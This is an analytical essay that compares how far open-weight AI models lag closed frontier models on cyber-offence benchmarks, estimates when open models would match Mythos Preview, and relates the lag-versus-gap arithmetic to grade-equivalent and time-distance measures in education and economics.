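AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives rates of progress for the short tasks. It estimates time horizons like METR's, but for 80% success instead of 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

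The gap in doublings is the lag divided by the average doubling time over the lookback window. The windows for open models from 2025 extend into 2024, partly before the period the faster estimate covers, so either estimate could be closer to the truth for these models. The table uses a lag of 8 months, the middle of the 2025 range, and shows the later doubling time at which the gap in doublings would have stayed the same.

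| Earlier doubling time, months | Gap in 2025, doublings | Later doubling time for an unchanged gap, if the lag is now 4 months | The same, if the lag is now 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 months | 4.1 months |

The gap narrowed if closed models doubled more slowly than this in the later window, and widened if they doubled faster. If they had kept to the 4.7-month trend, a 4-month lag would have meant a narrower gap in both rows.

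Frontier task lengths probably doubled in less than the 2.4 months in the bottom row. That rate would multiply the task length by about 3.3 in four months. AISI put Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Suppose Opus 4.6, four months later, managed an hour. The frontier would have needed to pass a little over three hours by June for the gap to widen. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. Six tasks are too few to determine either model's task length, and AISI warns that both models are at the limit of what the set can measure, but a length above three hours seems likely.

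The gap between open and closed models on The Last Ones probably widened too, at least compared with early 2025. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. A later version of Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, so it averaged at least 19 steps, about 8 more than GLM-5.2. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, which cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, puts the best closed model below 2 steps in about September 2024. By November 2025, Opus 4.5 had got about as far as GLM-5.2 later did. If closed models improved steadily between those dates, they completed fewer than 8 steps until about the middle of 2025, so open models couldn't have been 8 steps behind before then.

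The change looks less dramatic on the Cyber ECI. Ho found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the index's linear trend and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend in February, Mythos Preview was about 9 months of normal progress ahead of Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 was about 5 months ahead. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on most of the tests, so in June it trailed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by roughly the same amounts.

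If closed models were on trend in 2025, a lag of 6 to 10 months represented 6 to 10 months of normal progress. So the gap stayed roughly the same if Mythos Preview counts as the frontier, and narrowed if it doesn't. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, so excluding it is reasonable when comparing what the public could use, but harder to justify when estimating how far open models still have to go.

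Scores on individual tests in mid-2026 show that the gap can be wide even when the lag is short. In CAISI's evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws in a browser component, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. If closed models gained those 36 points during GLM-5.2's four-month lag, they were improving at a rate of more than 100 points a year, which could not continue for a full year on a test with a maximum score of 100%.

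Weeks later, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) described the remaining gap on cyber tasks as "real but narrowing" and noted that Kimi K3 had raised the open-weight record on ExploitBench from 24% to 32%. That increase shows progress by open models, but not whether the gap narrowed. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for leading American models, a gap of 44 points. The comparison models differ, so the increase from 36 points to 44 is rough, but these scores don't support the claim that the gap was narrowing.

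### A countdown to an open-weight Mythos

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, forecast when comparable open models would arrive. He assumed that open models were 8 to 12 months behind and subtracted the months that had already passed. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, replied that the lag was four months, the same average that Epoch AI had just published for its general index. That month, AISI's Andrew Strait said the lag might be five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

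Counted from Mythos Preview's announcement in April, Naam's figure gives August 2026, Strait's gives September to November, and Mollick's gives December 2026 to April 2027.

All three figures are backward-looking lags, while the countdown needs the forward-looking lag. Both lags cover the same score gap, so

wait = lag × (closed models' past rate) / (open models' future rate),

where the past rate is the average over the lookback window and the future rate is the average over the wait. Subtracting elapsed months from the lag assumes that the two rates are equal.

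A jump at the frontier makes that assumption much harder to meet. Suppose open and closed models both gain one point a month, and open models are 6 points and 6 months behind. Then a new closed model scores 7 points above the old record. The lag that day is still 6 months, but the gap is now 13 points, which open models would need 13 months to close at one point a month. To close it within the 6-month warning time, they would have to improve more than twice as fast as before.

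In July, AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open models soon did, although the date depends on what counts as a match. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic at the end of September, states that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Its example, GLM-5.3, came out in August, exactly when Naam's figure implied. On the Cyber ECI, however, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points below Mythos Preview in October.

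Kimi K3.1 Pro provided a stricter match. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, a lag of about five months, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, open models reached Mythos Preview's April level within seven months. That is the end of Strait's range and a month before the start of Mollick's.

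The shorter countdowns were fairly accurate, but only because open models sped up. In June, the best open model had reached the level closed models were at in February. By Ho's trend, Mythos Preview was about nine months of normal progress beyond that level, and open developers closed that gap in two to five months, depending on which match one accepts. If they had kept to the frontier's earlier pace, an open model would have reached Mythos Preview's level around March 2027, within Mollick's range.

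The same calculation applies to today's closed models. In October, GLM-5.3 was 11 points below the closed leaders on the Cyber ECI. How soon an open model scores 171 depends on how fast open models improve from there.

| Open models' future rate, points a year | Wait from mid-October 2026, months |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13 |
| 15 | 9 |
| 20 | 7 |
| 30 | 4 |

Closed models gained those 11 points in 6 to 7 months, or about 20 points a year. Using the lag as a countdown is therefore the same as choosing the third row.

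The frontier has since advanced again, at least on AISI's tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved its hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Such a result sets a new date from which to measure open models' lag, but it doesn't show how many points they have to gain, so the lag can't be estimated by dividing that gap by their rate of progress.

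### How much of the lag defenders can use

Even with an accurate forecast of the release date, defenders wouldn't know how long they have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three periods: the lag between releases, the time attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route, and the time defenders need to get one they can legally use. Attackers might gain access to a closed model before an open one exists, which would shorten the warning. Defenders can start using the warning time only when they get access themselves. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, but organisations outside the programme couldn't start then.

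Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until the fix is installed. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a fix for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. With a lag of four months, an open model could arrive while many of those machines were still exposed, even if defenders found the flaw and wrote the fix on the first day. However, the review found no noticeable change so far in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks, so attacks would not necessarily follow immediately after a capable open model arrives.

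## School grade equivalents and economic time distance: the same conversion in older fields

Education researchers and economists were converting gaps into years long before anyone did so for AI models. In American schools, gaps in test scores and gaps in school years have been known to differ since at least 1966. A government survey that year found that Black pupils were about as far behind white pupils in test scores in grade 12 as in grade 6, but twice as many school years behind.

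### What a grade equivalent is

A grade equivalent is the point in school at which the average pupil gets a given score. Test publishers give linked tests to large samples of pupils in each grade and plot the average or median score against year and month of schooling. If the average pupil scores 200 in the fifth month of grade 4, a sixth-grader who scores 200 has a grade equivalent of 4.5. The time lag between AI models is also measured along the horizontal axis, but with release dates instead of time in school.

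Lee, Finn and Liu discuss a well-known weakness of the measure in *Time-Indexed Effect Size Metric for K-12 Reading and Math Education Evaluation*. A pupil who scores two years above her grade on her own grade's test might not reach the average on the test for pupils two years older, because that test covers material she hasn't studied. Lee and colleagues consider this less of a problem when comparing group averages, provided the tests for neighbouring grades overlap enough. Comparisons between AI models have a similar problem, since an open model that matches an older closed model on one benchmark may be well behind it on another.

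### The Coleman report

*Equality of Educational Opportunity* (Coleman, 1966) reported the results of a survey that Congress ordered in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It expressed most score gaps in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. A pupil one standard deviation below the average typically scores higher than only about 16% of pupils.

Three of the tests used the same units in grades 6, 9 and 12, so Coleman could also measure how many grade levels one group was behind another. The table compares Black and white pupils in the metropolitan Northeast.

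| Test | Gap in grades 6, 9 and 12, standard deviations | Lag in grades 6, 9 and 12, grade levels |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal ability | 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.6, 2.4, 3.3 |
| Reading | 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.8, 2.6, 2.9 |
| Mathematics | 1.1, 1.0, 1.1 | 2.0, 2.8, 5.2 |

For some other groups, the gap in standard deviations shrank while the lag in grade levels grew. Compared with white pupils in the metropolitan Northeast, Puerto Rican pupils were 1.7 standard deviations behind in verbal ability in grade 6 and 1.2 behind in grade 12, but their lag grew from 2.7 grade levels to 3.6. In mathematics, Mexican American pupils' gap fell from 1.2 standard deviations to 0.8, while their lag grew from 2.2 grade levels to 4.1.

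Coleman explained the disagreement with a chart of average scores by grade. A horizontal line from the Black average to the white curve gets longer in the higher grades because one standard deviation covers more years of schooling there. Among white pupils, one standard deviation equaled about a year and a half of schooling in grade 6 and three and a quarter years in grade 12. Dividing the verbal gap by the lag gives white pupils' average growth over the lookback window, about 0.63 standard deviations a year for grade 6 and 0.33 for grade 12. The slower growth in the higher grades resembles the slow-down case for AI models.

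Coleman calculated the standard deviation separately for each grade, so the size of the unit could change between grades. One standard deviation may cover more years in grade 12 because pupils learn more slowly, because their scores are more spread out, or both. SemiAnalysis's AI comparisons have the same problem because they set the best score to 100 separately in each era.

The lags in grade 6 are also partly guesswork. A sixth-grader 1.6 years behind is at the level of grade 4.4, but the linked scores started at grade 6. Coleman extended the curve for white pupils down to grade 3 by assuming that younger pupils had improved even faster. The growth in the lag from grade 9 to grade 12 doesn't depend on this assumption.

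The survey also tested every grade in the same autumn, so the twelfth-graders were different pupils from the sixth-graders. In the metropolitan North and West, 20% of Black 16- and 17-year-olds were no longer in school. If weaker pupils were more likely to leave, the grade 12 figures understate both the gap and the lag.

Readers could describe the same results by relative standing or by years behind. Jencks (1969), in *A Reappraisal of the Most Controversial Educational Document of Our Time*, wrote that the relative disparity persisted through school and that the absolute difference, measured in years, therefore grew. A 6-year-old who scored below 85% of classmates was about one year behind, and a 16-year-old in the same position was more than two years behind. Decades later, Education Next's *Educational Achievement and Black-White Inequality* still answered "It depends on how you measure"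 when it asked whether the gap narrows or widens during school.

Whether standard deviations or grade levels are more useful depends on the decision. A college that admits the highest scorers cares about a pupil's position among others of the same age, which standard deviations describe. A teacher deciding what to teach needs something closer to grade levels. Jencks noted that most Black sixth-graders attended schools where the majority read at a fourth- or fifth-grade level, so a child who could read at sixth-grade level would probably not be pushed to do so.

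### Why a constant gap becomes a longer lag

Later data show how much yearly growth slows as pupils get older. In *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2007) used the national samples for seven reading tests and six mathematics tests. They divided each year's increase in the average score by the standard deviation of scores in the two grades. Reading scores rose by 1.52 standard deviations between kindergarten and grade 1, by 0.32 between grades 5 and 6, and by only 0.06 between grades 11 and 12. Mathematics scores followed much the same pattern. Hill and colleagues caution that tests for older pupils may not match what schools teach, and that dropouts change who is in the sample.

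These averages can convert a gap of one standard deviation in reading into years. The table compares the lookback lag with the quick estimate, which uses only the latest year's gain. Adding up yearly gains gives only an approximate lag, because each gain is measured against a slightly different standard deviation.

| Grade | Lookback lag, years | Quick estimate, years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
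| 6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 5.3 | 16.7 |

The quick estimate is fairly close until grade 9 but more than three times too long in grade 12, when pupils have barely improved over the past year. It is also unstable there. The final year's gain is 0.06 with a margin of error of 0.11, so the true gain could be 0.17 or zero. A gain of 0.17 would make the quick estimate 5.9 years and a gain of zero would make it infinite, while the lookback lag would only range from 4.8 to 5.5 years.

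Lee and colleagues produced a similarly large figure when they estimated how long Black pupils would need to reach white pupils' present average if they kept improving at the rate typical of Black pupils in their current grade. In reading, the estimate was 1.5 years in grade 4, 4.7 in grade 8 and 13.6 in grade 12, although the gap in standard deviations stayed roughly constant.

The last figure, 13.6 years, comes from dividing a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations by growth of 0.05 a year. Working backwards through Hill and colleagues' averages gives about four years for the same gap. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the 13.6-year figure is hypothetical, because it assumes that pupils keep learning grade 12 material at the grade 12 rate. They also suspect that pupils may try less hard on tests at the end of high school, which would make growth look slower than it is.

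### Months of learning and their critics

Researchers use the same conversion to report the effects of education programmes. If a programme raises scores by 0.13 standard deviations and pupils normally gain 0.59 in a year, its effect equals 0.22 years of normal growth, so someone could claim that pupils got 1.22 years of learning in one year. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) uses this example and argues that the metric has major flaws, even though it seems much easier to understand than a standard deviation.

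One problem is that the conversion depends heavily on the pupils' age. With Hill and colleagues' reading averages, an effect of 0.13 converts to about seven weeks for pupils finishing grade 2 and more than two years for those finishing grade 12.

The result also depends on the growth rate chosen. The RAND researchers estimated normal growth in several ways, using data from 100 schools that had adopted personalised learning. The time estimates agreed best for grade 6 reading, where they ranged from 0.15 to 0.41 extra years. For grade 11 reading, they ranged from a gain of 37 years to a loss of 276, because some estimates of normal growth were close to zero. Converting the same grade 11 effect into percentiles gave a drop of 8 or 9 points for a typical pupil, whichever method the researchers used.

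The RAND researchers recommended percentiles and advised against converting effects into time. Lee and colleagues instead treat time as a supplement to standard deviations, and their analysis of a class-size experiment in Tennessee is a good argument for keeping the time measure. The experiment randomly assigned pupils to small or larger classes from kindergarten to grade 3. In mathematics, the advantage of small classes shrank every year when measured in standard deviations, but stayed at about a month and a half of schooling. Among Black pupils, it shrank after grade 1 in standard deviations but grew when measured in time.

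The time measure shows that pupils in larger classes would need at least as long as before to catch up, but an official who saw only the standard deviations might conclude that the benefit was fading. RAND's objection is strongest in the later grades, where growth is close to zero. In the early grades, a consistent method could still show a useful trend, although the exact number of months would be uncertain.

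### Sicherl's time distance

Economists have a similar choice when they compare countries. They usually use static measures, such as the percentage by which one country's income exceeds another's this year. Sicherl introduced his version of the lag, time distance, to complement these measures rather than replace them.

Sicherl later applied time distance to life expectancy, where the difference between women and men in the European Union is less than 7%. Because life expectancy rises slowly, even a small percentage difference can mean a long time lag. Suppose women live to 83 on average and men to 78, a difference of 6.4%, and women's life expectancy has been rising by 0.2 years annually. Women then reached men's current level 25 years ago. If one country's income is 6.4% higher than another's and has been growing by 3% a year, the time distance is only about two years.

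The percentage is the same in both cases, so percentages alone would hide the difference between a two-year lag and a twenty-five-year one, while time alone might make the men's disadvantage look enormous. Sicherl argues for reporting both because either measure alone can misrepresent the size of a disparity. He also argues that everyone understands years and can compare them across subjects, whereas a percentage of income and a percentage of life expectancy have little in common. As with AI models, though, equal lags aren't necessarily equally serious.

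### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The same arithmetic applies in all three fields, including the condition under which the gap and the lag move in opposite directions. The objection that score gaps depend on an arbitrary scale also applies in education. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, rescaled reading scores without changing the order of the pupils. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap over the first years of school in one dataset and greatly reduced that growth in another.

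Rescaling doesn't change an AI model's lag, but it can change a lag between groups of pupils. Suppose two pupils in one group score 10 and 30, and two in another both score 20. Both averages are 20, so the groups are level. Squaring every score changes the averages to 500 and 400, which puts the first group ahead. Lags based on medians largely avoid this problem. An AI frontier on a single test does too, because it consists of one model's score at a time.

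The fields differ most in how well researchers can measure the leader's rate of progress. Thousands of pupils pass from grade 6 to grade 7 every year, so researchers can measure normal growth between those grades repeatedly and use it to predict how next year's pupils will do. The frontier of closed AI models passes each score only once. Epoch AI estimated the frontier rate from 17 record-setting models, whereas the two studies behind Lee and colleagues' growth rates included nearly 6,000 and nearly 11,000 pupils. Countries are more like AI models because each has only one history, although annual statistics usually change more smoothly than a record that jumps with each release.

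Even large samples can give different conversion rates. Lee and colleagues found that reading scores rose by 2.17 standard deviations between grades 1 and 3 when researchers followed the same pupils, but by 1.51 in the test publishers' samples, which had different pupils in each grade. A score gap equal to one year of growth at the lower rate is about eight months of growth at the higher rate.
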